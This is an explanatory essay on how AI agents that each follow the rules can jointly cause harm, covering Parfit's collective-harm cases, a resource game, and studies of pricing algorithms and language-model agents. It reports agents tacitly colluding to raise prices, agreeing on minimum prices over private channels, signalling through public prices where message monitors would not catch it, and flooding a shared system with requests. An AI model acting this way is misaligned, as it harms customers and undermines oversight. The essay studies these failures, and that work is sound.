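# Training AI agents to avoid harmful collective outcomes when no single action is wrong

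## How a group can cause harm when no member does wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a large language model that books travel and writes code, or a much smaller program trained to set one shop's prices. Several agents can each follow the rules and do their tasks well, yet together produce a result that harms them or other people. For example, prices may stay high, a shared resource may run out or a system may jam, even though a review of each action on its own would find nothing wrong.

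*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes this pattern among fishermen who earn their living separately on a large lake. Any of them who fishes without limit catches more over the next few seasons, but lowers the total catch by a much larger amount. Because the lake has many fishermen, each of the others loses very little, and the fishermen believe that such small losses do not matter morally. They "never do what they believe to be wrong", but because nobody limits their catch, after a few seasons they cannot feed their children.

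Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, expect similar trouble from AI. They argue that agents that are each competent at their own objective may together produce inefficient, biased or unstable results, and that nobody can reliably infer a population's behaviour from that of its members. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, likewise hold that a system can behave badly even when its parts behave well. Neither work is strong evidence of how often this happens. Lee and colleagues set out a research agenda and rely on other people's experiments, while Darius and colleagues reason largely from invented scenarios. A small game is enough to show that it can happen, without any experiment.

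### Four agents and one resource

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. The joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take at one moment. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and Roughgarden (2009) calls it unsurprising that equilibria are typically inefficient.

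Welfare is the total value of an outcome to everyone who counts. That may include people who are not players, such as the customers of shops whose agents set prices. An externality is a harm or benefit of an agent's action that falls on others. Parfit gives the example of a commuter who takes the car instead of the bus when the roads are already full. The commuter saves some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. The externality is their combined delay of about 33 minutes.

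Now let four agents draw on a shared resource, say a fishing ground, or a computing cluster that slows down under load. Agent i takes x_i units, the four together take X, and each unit is worth 100 − X to the agent that holds it. Agent i therefore earns

x_i × (100 − X).

Nobody outside the four has a stake in this game, so welfare is the sum of their earnings, X × (100 − X).

Taking slightly more of the resource earns an agent 100 − X per extra unit, but each extra unit also lowers the value of each of the x_i units the agent already holds by 1. The agent gains by taking more as long as 100 − X is larger than x_i, and stops where the two are equal. All four agents face the same condition, so they take the same amount, x, and X = 4x. Then x = 100 − 4x, which gives x = 20. The agents take 80 units in total, each unit is worth 20, each agent earns 400, and welfare is 1,600. This is the only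 equilibrium of the game.

Welfare is zero when X is 0 or 100, and it peaks at 2,500 when X is 50. If the agents split that 50 equally, each gets 12.5 units worth 50 apiece and earns 625, which is more than any of them earns in equilibrium.

The externality explains the gap. Each extra unit an agent takes also lowers the value of the other agents' units, and the taker's own payoff does not include that loss. When all four take 12.5, an agent that takes slightly more gains 37.5 per extra unit and the other three together lose 37.5, so welfare is at its maximum. When all four take 20, the last small amount an agent takes gains it nothing, while the other three together lose 60 per unit.

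Suppose for a moment that each agent can choose only between 12.5 and 20 units. One agent's earnings are then as follows.

| | Other three take 12.5 each | Other three take 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 12.5 | 625 | 343.75 |
| Agent takes 20 | 850 | 400 |

An agent earns more by taking 20 in both columns, yet all four earn less when they all take 20 than when they all take 12.5. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. If one agent takes 12.5 while the others take 20, it earns 56.25 less and each of the others earns 150 more. The temptation to take more is greater when agents can choose any amount. Against three agents that take 12.5 each, the most profitable take is 31.25, which earns about 977 and cuts each of the others' earnings from 625 to about 391.

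The price of anarchy is the usual measure of how much welfare an equilibrium wastes. According to *Why Study the Price of Anarchy?*, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou began studying it in 1999 by asking how much worse off selfishness leaves people. *Inefficiency of Equilibria* (2026), a University of Edinburgh lecture, defines it as the highest welfare that any joint action could reach, divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. For the resource game, that is 2,500 / 1,600, or about 1.56. A ratio of 1 would mean that the worst equilibrium loses no welfare.

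When a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy is calculated from the one with the lowest total score. The Edinburgh lecture uses the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each scores 6. If only one swerves, that driver scores 2 and the other scores 7. If neither swerves, both score 0. Both swerving gives the highest total, 12, but it is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by going straight. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other does not, for a total of 9. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, and the total averages about 9.3. The lowest equilibrium total is 9, so the price of anarchy is 12 / 9, or about 1.33.

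In the resource game, the price of anarchy also grows with the number of agents. With n agents instead of four, the same steps show that each agent takes 100 / (n + 1) at equilibrium and that the price of anarchy is (n + 1)² / 4n. This is 1 for a single agent and about 25 for ninety-nine agents, who would together destroy 96 per cent of what the resource could have yielded.

### Three meanings of "no action was wrong"

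The claim that none of the four agents in equilibrium did anything wrong could mean any of three things, which are not always true together.

In the simplest sense, no member does wrong when no action breaks a rule. The resource game doesn't limit what an agent may take, so taking 20 units is within the rules, and so is taking 31.25. Whether an action is wrong in this sense depends on the rules as well as the action. A limit of 12.5 would make taking 20 units a violation, even though the effect on others would be the same.

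The declaration might instead mean that each action would leave nobody worse off if the agent acted alone. An agent that takes 20 units from an otherwise idle resource earns 80 per unit and deprives no one. If the other three agents also take 20 units each, the same action earns the agent 400 and lowers the other three agents' combined earnings from 2,400 to 1,200. A developer who tests the agent by itself will not see this harm.

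An act that is harmless in isolation is easy to confuse with one that makes no difference given what others do. Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) discusses two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot is harmless in isolation, but neither made the outcome worse, because the victim would have died from the other bullet.

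Finally, the action might have been the agent's best choice given what the others chose. In the resource game, taking 20 units is best for the agent itself when the others take 60. Agents with no self-interest can end up in the same position. Parfit took an example from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which two people each choose A or B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, each has done the most good possible given the other's choice, since switching to B alone would have made the outcome worse. Parfit concluded that each acts rightly but the two together act wrongly, because together they had an option that neither had alone.

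He thought the case was easy in practice because the best outcome stands out, so each person can expect the other to aim for it. Problems arise when no outcome stands out, or when one person has been given reason to expect an A.

### Whether imperceptible harms can be wrong

So far, "wrong" has meant wrong by some test applied to one agent at a time. In 1984, Parfit argued that a common test of this kind is mistaken. Many people believe that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects on other people if none of them could ever notice those effects. Parfit asked what would follow if this were true.

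Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. If, as is commonly believed, imperceptible effects on others cannot make an act wrong, then the torturers are no longer acting wrongly, a conclusion Parfit found absurd.

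Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. One is that each torturer adds to every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and that these tiny additions across a thousand victims make a large total. This assumes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit defended the assumption with a case in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he cannot detect. But a full pint plainly relieves a man's thirst more than a tenth of a pint does, so at least some of the pints added between the 100th and the 1,000th must relieve thirst, even though no man can detect the difference any one of them makes.

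The other explanation is based on what the group does together. Suppose people would suffer if enough members of a group acted in a certain way, and would suffer most if all of them did. A member who knows this, and believes that enough of the others will act that way, does wrong by joining in. In 1984 Parfit preferred this explanation as the less controversial one, but in 1988 he wrote that the effects of single acts were explanation enough, partly because it is hard to say who belongs to the group without first asking whose acts have effects. The philosopher Julia Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* illustrates this difficulty with a torturer whose turn of the dial makes no difference, and who can ask why it should count among the acts that do the harm.

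Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that we can explain why an individual should not act in these cases without appealing to the group. In most such cases, he says, the harm increases only when the number of acts reaches certain thresholds. A butcher, for example, orders another crate of 25 chickens only when about 25 have been sold, so most purchases change nothing. But a shopper does not know how many others will buy that day, and there is a one-in-25 chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case one fewer purchase would have meant one fewer crate. A one-in-25 chance of affecting 25 chickens works out to one chicken on average, whatever the size of the crate. So a shopper who thinks that the suffering of one chicken outweighs the pleasure of eating it has a reason not to buy, although the purchase will probably make no difference. Kagan treats overfishing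 in the same way, since catching one fish too many takes the stock below the level at which it can recover, and nobody knows which fish that is.

The case of the torturers looks harder to explain, since no single step seems to cause a jump in the victim's pain. Kagan argues that such a case cannot exist as described. If the victim were asked at every setting of the machine whether it hurts, the answer would be no at zero and yes at a thousand, so it must change somewhere in between, if only from a confident no to a hesitant one. At least one step therefore alters how the victim feels, which makes this another case in which each act has a small chance of doing real harm.

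This is a strong reply, but Kagan himself points out a gap in it, which is that it relies on the shopper not knowing how many others will buy. Suppose the shopper knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. A 67th purchase then triggers nothing, and Kagan accepts that the argument against it no longer applies. Each of the 67 could correctly reason the same way, and the butcher would still order two crates. Agents with good information about one another could be in that position more often than shoppers are.

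Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, objects that expected harm is also a poor guide to individual duty. She imagines Ms Lavish, who takes her large car out for fun most Sundays, and Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. In the example, one trip by either woman produces the same emissions and the same pleasure. Judged by expected harm, both trips are therefore wrong if the chance of triggering further climate damage is large enough to outweigh the pleasure, and both are permissible if it is not. Nefsky finds either result implausible. Her objection counts against expected harm as a complete account of what a person owes, but it is weaker against Kagan's narrower point that an act which will probably change nothing can still have an expected harm worth counting.

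The resource game is one of the easier cases in this dispute. It has no thresholds, and every unit taken has a definite effect on the other agents' earnings. Once all four agents take more than 12.5 units each, a further unit reduces the others' combined earnings by more than it adds to the taker's, which anyone can see by adding up the effects of that single act. The agents end up taking 20 units each because each agent's own earnings don't include the losses it causes the others.

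### Routes to collective harm

In the resource game, the harm comes from incentives, because each agent's goal favours an action that harms others more than it benefits the agent. The harm can also fall on people outside the group. In tacit collusion, for example, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, so their customers pay more.

Similarity and conformity among agents can cause harm even when no agent gains at another's expense. Identical models may all make the same choice at once and overload whatever they chose, and agents that copy one another may disregard what each of them knows. Lee and colleagues describe a prediction market, where bets on future events are meant to pool information. If the agents herd towards the earliest signals, minority views drop out and the price no longer reflects what the agents collectively know. Paying every agent more for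 a correct forecast would not obviously help, since each may already be following the crowd in the hope of being right.

Agents can also cause harm through side effects that fall outside every agent's task and appear only when their actions combine. In Kagan's example, thousands of factories have smokestacks so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one factory. One molecule does no harm, but people who take in thousands fall ill. No factory exists to make people ill, and a measure of how well each one does its job would not detect the illness.

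The routes can overlap, as when identical agents also compete for the same resource. None of them involves agents that break rules, attack systems or conspire on instruction. Roughgarden observes that computer science traditionally sorted agents into the obedient and the adversarial, but that many modern applications involve agents that pursue their own interests. Defences against adversaries are designed to detect forbidden acts, so they would miss the four agents in the resource game, which commit none.

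## How reward-seeking agents settle into harmful equilibria

An equation shows that the four agents in the resource game end up at 20 units each. Trained agents try actions and keep the ones that raised their own reward, and they rarely solve such equations. This trial and error can lead them to the same point even if they know nothing about the game.

Suppose all four agents start at 12.5 units each, where their combined earnings are highest. At each step, every agent estimates how much its earnings would rise per extra unit and increases its take by a tenth of that estimate. The first estimate is 37.5, so each agent moves up to 16.25 units. An agent that did this alone would earn about 752, but because all four do it, the value of a unit falls to 35 and each agent earns about 569, down from 625. Each agent still estimates that it would earn more by taking more, so they all increase to about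 18.1 units and then 19.1, while each agent's earnings fall to about 498 and then 453. They settle at 20 units each, earning 400. At every step, an agent's increase would have raised its earnings if the others had kept their takes unchanged.

In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment and does not account for their learning.

### Learning to defect

In the resource game, an agent cooperates or defects through a single choice of quantity. Most real tasks take many small steps, and no single step is cooperative or uncooperative. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore applied the two labels to whole policies. They trained agents under different conditions, sorted the resulting policies into cooperative and defecting ones, played them against each other and recorded average payoffs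 in a two-by-two table.

They called a game a sequential social dilemma if this table showed that mutual cooperation earns more than mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, or an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited. Agents must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating with it) or fear (defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating with it). Agents in the resource game have both greed, since 850 is more than 625, and fear, since 400 is more than 343.75.

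In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves more apples for the agent that fired. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful.

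The harm in Gathering comes from fighting, not from over-harvesting. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes another version of the game that is closer to Parfit's lake. In that version, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, so an agent that strips a patch gains immediately but leaves fewer apples for everyone later.

Leibo and colleagues also found that more capable agents could be better or worse for the group, depending on the game. In Gathering, larger neural networks produced more aggression, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a hunting game called Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it, larger networks produced more cooperation, because meeting up was the harder skill. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with two layers of 32 units, so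 these results are mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that agents can learn to defect from their own rewards alone.

### When restraint is the harm

The restraint that would have saved the fishermen can do harm among sellers, where it works like a cartel. Suppose the four agents are now firms with no costs. Each puts x_i units on sale, and the market price is 100 − X. The firms earn exactly what the agents earned in the resource game, but their choices now also affect customers. If each firm sells 12.5 units instead of 20, the price rises from 20 to 50 and the firms' combined profit rises from 1,600 to 2,500. The customers' gain, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, falls from 3,200 to 1,250. Total welfare therefore falls from 4,800 to 3,750.

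As in the resource game, each firm is tempted to go back to selling 20 units, so restraint can last only if the game repeats and the firms react to one another. Economists describe an agent's patience by a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. With δ = 0.95, earning 625 in every period is worth 625 / (1 − 0.95), or 12,500. A firm that sells 20 units once earns 850 in that period. If the other firms ignore this and restraint resumes in the next period, the firm's total is 12,725, so it gains by selling more. If the others respond and every firm sells 20 for the next two periods before restraint resumes, its total is only about 12,308, less than it would have earned by keeping to the lower output.

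Retaliation doesn't deter impatient agents. With a discount factor of δ = 0.35, a firm gets about 962 from continued restraint and at least 1,065 from abandoning it, even if the others retaliate forever.

### How pricing algorithms learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such retaliation unaided. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation s and an action a. The entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation. After each period, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

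new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit the agent just made, s′ is the situation that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for that situation. The learning rate α sets how much the new experience replaces the old estimate. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random, and these random choices become rarer over time.

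In this experiment, an action was a price, and the situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. The formula has no term for rivals or punishment, but the entries it produces can reflect both. The entry for a price cut combines one period of extra profit with the value of the situation that follows. If the rival responds with low prices, that situation is worth little, and each such experience lowers the entry for cutting. Once that entry falls below the entry for holding the price, the agent stops cutting.

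Calvano and colleagues gave each seller 15 possible prices, so each agent's table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and in nearly all of them both agents' strategies eventually stayed unchanged for 100,000 periods. In a typical setting, this took 850,000 periods on average. They scored profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the competitive level, to 100 per cent, the level a monopolist would earn. Across all settings, the average score was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main case, it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

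They then forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period and watched how both agents responded. When the two agents had settled on a price of 1.78, the other agent cut its price to about 1.54 in the following period, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both agents usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. More than 95 per cent of forced cuts reduced the total profit of the agent that made them, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

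The agents also priced close to the competitive level when retaliation could not work. Agents without memory of past prices made only modest gains. When δ was 0.35, the profit measure fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that 16 per cent. The arithmetic for impatient firms would predict this fall.

### Collusion or failed learning

Other economists and computer scientists think many of these high prices come from poor learning. An agent that experiments too little may have tried a price cut only a few times, early on, when its rival was still choosing prices at random. Its table entry for that cut may then understate what the cut would earn against a rival that now charges a steady high price. The agent keeps its price high because it never finds out that a cut would raise its profit.

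Two copies of the same pricing algorithm can keep prices high without any threat to punish undercutting. Upper confidence bound (UCB), for example, chooses the action with the highest plausible reward and makes no random choices. Two copies of it tend to try the same prices at about the same time, so each copy's data links high prices with high profits and rarely shows what undercutting would earn.

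Calvano and colleagues acknowledge a 2008 finding by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak that Q-learning sellers cut their output below the competitive level, and that sellers with no memory cut it even further. Agents without memory cannot punish anyone, so failed learning is the more likely explanation for their lower output. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reports that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin more recently found no collusion among Q-learning agents that experimented enough.

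Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner also studied algorithms that learn only from the profit on the price they just charged. They proved that a large class of algorithms, which rarely choose a price with a clearly lower average reward than another, ends at or next to the competitive price in standard models of price competition. In their experiments, prices stayed high only when a few sellers all used the same version of UCB or Q-learning, and fell quickly once the sellers used different algorithms.

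*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard algorithms in every pairing, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. After ten million periods, prices had become competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm and in five of the seven with it.

The practical objections are also serious. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel found that Q-learning takes so long to reach collusive strategies that they would not matter to a firm. Competitors would also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though other pricing rules would earn them more. They think this much coordination would need an explicit cartel. Calvano and colleagues' results partly support this. When they paired trained agents with new partners, the profit measure fell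 from 85 to about 20 per cent, but it then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Failed learning doesn't explain well how the agents responded to forced price cuts. An agent that kept its price high only because of a wrong table entry would have no reason to respond to a cut by lowering its own price and then raising it again. In about half of the sessions in the main case, each agent's strategy was the best reply to the other's, and the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2 per cent. The punishment in these experiments therefore seems real, but it arose under conditions that few firms would create.

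Prices can stay high by mistake or because cutting them is unprofitable. Customers pay the same high price either way, but better learning algorithms would correct only the mistake.

### What language models do without training

Large language models remove the main practical obstacle, because they can set prices sensibly from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents could not message each other.

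The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to experiment and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were higher under the first, and profits there came close to those of a monopolist. A shop owner could easily choose either wording without intending to raise prices across the market.

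Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. So the notes affect prices, but too little to explain most of the gap.

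There were also signs of reward and punishment. When a rival raised or lowered its price, an agent tended to move its own price in the same direction one period later, by about a tenth as much under the first instructions and about a fiftieth as much under the second. This response is far weaker than the retaliation Calvano and colleagues provoked, and it is only a correlation, because no price cuts were forced to test it.

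The high prices persisted when the two sellers had different instructions, when demand varied at random, and when the sellers were told that early profit was better than late profit. In February 2026 the team repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, and the average price was 1.79. That is roughly 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price in this market (about 1.47) to the monopoly price (about 1.93). Language models can also restrict competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the goods between them.

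Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold the same goods, bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This was an ordinary cartel, which a monitor could catch by reading the messages. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using only a public board that listed what each was charging.

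Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price. But the game does show that agents can still coordinate without private messages, because they can signal to each other through public prices.

### Whether differences between agents protect customers

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same program. Real competitors may buy programs from different vendors, give them different instructions and hold different data. If collusion depends on similarity between sellers, these differences might prevent it.

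Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a long or a short horizon, and limited some agents' access to competitors' past prices. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
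|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller model (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
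| Five patient agents | 3% |

Several of these differences weakened collusion for reasons that theory would predict. An impatient agent has more to gain from a quick price cut, and an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to retaliate. When the models differed in size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed, which took longer but led to almost the same final price. Adding more sellers eventually brought prices down, but prices ended further above the competitive level with three agents than with two.

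*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives less reason to rely on variety among agents. Lee placed the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. On Calvano and colleagues' profit scale, markets with only Claude agents reached 79 per cent, those with only Gemini agents 72 per cent, and DeepSeek markets 24 per cent.

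Markets with only GPT agents scored below zero because their average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price of 2.05, which lost the sellers both customers and profit. A regulator who looked only at the sellers' profits would have mistaken these markets for competitive ones.

On average, markets that mixed different models were not significantly less collusive than markets with only one model. Two Gemini agents with two Claude agents had a collusion score of 92 per cent, higher than either model scored in a market of its own. Two Gemini agents with two DeepSeek agents scored 73 per cent, about three times the score for DeepSeek alone. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and its markets tended to settle at high prices. Only the market with one agent from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model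 market, with a score of 2 per cent.

Lee's comparisons of particular pairs are tentative, because none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Lee also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the ranking may not carry over to stronger versions of the models. But the overall finding fits an earlier experiment that Lee cites, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

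In Lee's mixed markets, the agent that kept prices up did not gain the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. Someone inspecting the agents one at a time would find it hard to decide which was at fault, because Gemini charged a high price and earned less from it, while DeepSeek undercut its competitor.

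How a firm connects a model to its market may matter as much as which model it buys. In their 2026 experiments, Bichler and colleagues had language models price identical products, a setting in which simple theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose the probabilities used to draw their next prices. Against copies of themselves, these agents moved towards competitive prices. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was decisive.

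Mixing the two kinds of arrangement could also keep prices high. One agent held a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Prices in these markets never settled, but both sellers could keep their prices above cost.

These studies suggest that variety among pricing agents helps when it makes an agent impatient or keeps it from seeing and responding to its rivals' prices. Buying agents from different vendors does not reliably do either. If one seller's agent starts with a high price and the others follow, variety can make matters worse.

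### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence predates the use of language models to set prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues compared margins at German petrol stations according to which local competitors had adopted pricing software. A station's margin is the gap between what it charges for fuel and what the fuel costs it. Lee reports that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

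This pattern suggests that the two programs affected each other. If the programs had only predicted demand more accurately, a station should have gained from adopting one whatever its neighbour did. Keppo and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that collusion needs similar sellers.

But higher margins don't show how the programs interacted. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts or followed fixed rules for quickly matching a competitor's prices. Lee cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which prices rise for all sellers just because some can change prices faster than others. Calvano and colleagues note that firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works and that collusion is hard to identify from market results alone.

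The evidence from the petrol stations also doesn't show what language models would do in their place. Keppo and colleagues ran laboratory experiments because firms had started using these models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

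## How similar or cooperative agents fail together

Each seller in the pricing experiments stood to gain from high prices. Agents with no such conflict of interest can still all make the same bad choice, copy one another's mistakes, or divide up a task so that no agent checks the whole.

### Copies that choose alike

Suppose a model makes a certain bad choice in 5 per cent of situations. If 20 agents make this mistake independently, on average one of them makes it at any given time, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. If the 20 agents are exact copies facing the same situation, usually none makes the mistake, but 5 per cent of the time they all do. The average number of bad choices is one in both cases, so the copies do more damage overall only if 20 simultaneous mistakes cause more than 20 times the harm of one. This can happen when a system has limited capacity.

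Anthropic saw this uniformity in several experiments with its own models. In one, 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate copies of the shared code. In another, each agent in a group had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a program for rendering realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

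The uniformity that produces duplicate names can also overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents were partly competing, as in the resource game, but a more varied group might have included some that waited. A reviewer who saw one agent's program would have had reason to object only if a rule limited the rate of requests, or if the reviewer knew how many other agents were doing the same.

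Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Their similarity could have helped them, because an agent that can expect its copies to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate.

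These are anecdotes, and Anthropic doesn't say how often such incidents happened. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. But it still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

Similarity is harmful in some tasks and useful in others. In the extreme case, two users give the same message to the same deterministic algorithm. According to *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), they get the lowest possible payoff in games where players must choose differently and the highest possible payoff in games where they must match.

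### A traffic jam among copies

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports how similarity hurt a group of agents in a game with two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on the same road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose a road in each round. When a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably see it and switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents chose the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. All ten groups were still jammed after 100 rounds.

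These agents were not in equilibrium, unlike the agents that take 20 units each in the resource game. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while a driver who switched alone would need only 26.4 minutes. The agents on the crowded road broke no rule, but each made a poor choice given what the others were doing.

Correcting all the agents in the same way would not have cleared the jam. When agents received no message and saw only their own recent trips, nearly all of them switched roads every morning, so the jam moved back and forth between the roads and trips averaged 96 minutes.

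Groups of 20 people did well in the same game, averaging about 62 minutes per trip even when they saw the warning. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80.

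The effect varied between models. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, the average trip under the warning fell to 70 to 75 minutes. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, jammed one road at its default reasoning setting with or without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the message.

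According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents can safely share one random rule as long as their draws are independent. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found one way this independence can fail. Groups of four agents chose, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The target was one-third participation, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the actual share and the target.

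Each agent's prompt could include an identifier, a random 32-character string representing a very large number. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often behaved as if they had converted this number to a fraction between 0 and 1 and took part if it was below one-third. When each agent had its own identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four agents saw the same identifier, each still took part about a third of the time, but all four made the same choice in 91 per cent of the Sol groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened in only about 20 per cent of groups.

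If four agents each take part with probability 1/3, independently of one another, their expected loss is (1/3 × 2/3) / 4, or about 0.056. If they always make the same choice, it rises to 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222. With a shared identifier, the observed losses were 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini. The groups would have had a lower loss, 0.111, if no agent had ever taken part. Yet someone checking any one agent would have found a participation rate close to the target and no fault in its behavior.

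### Agents that follow the majority

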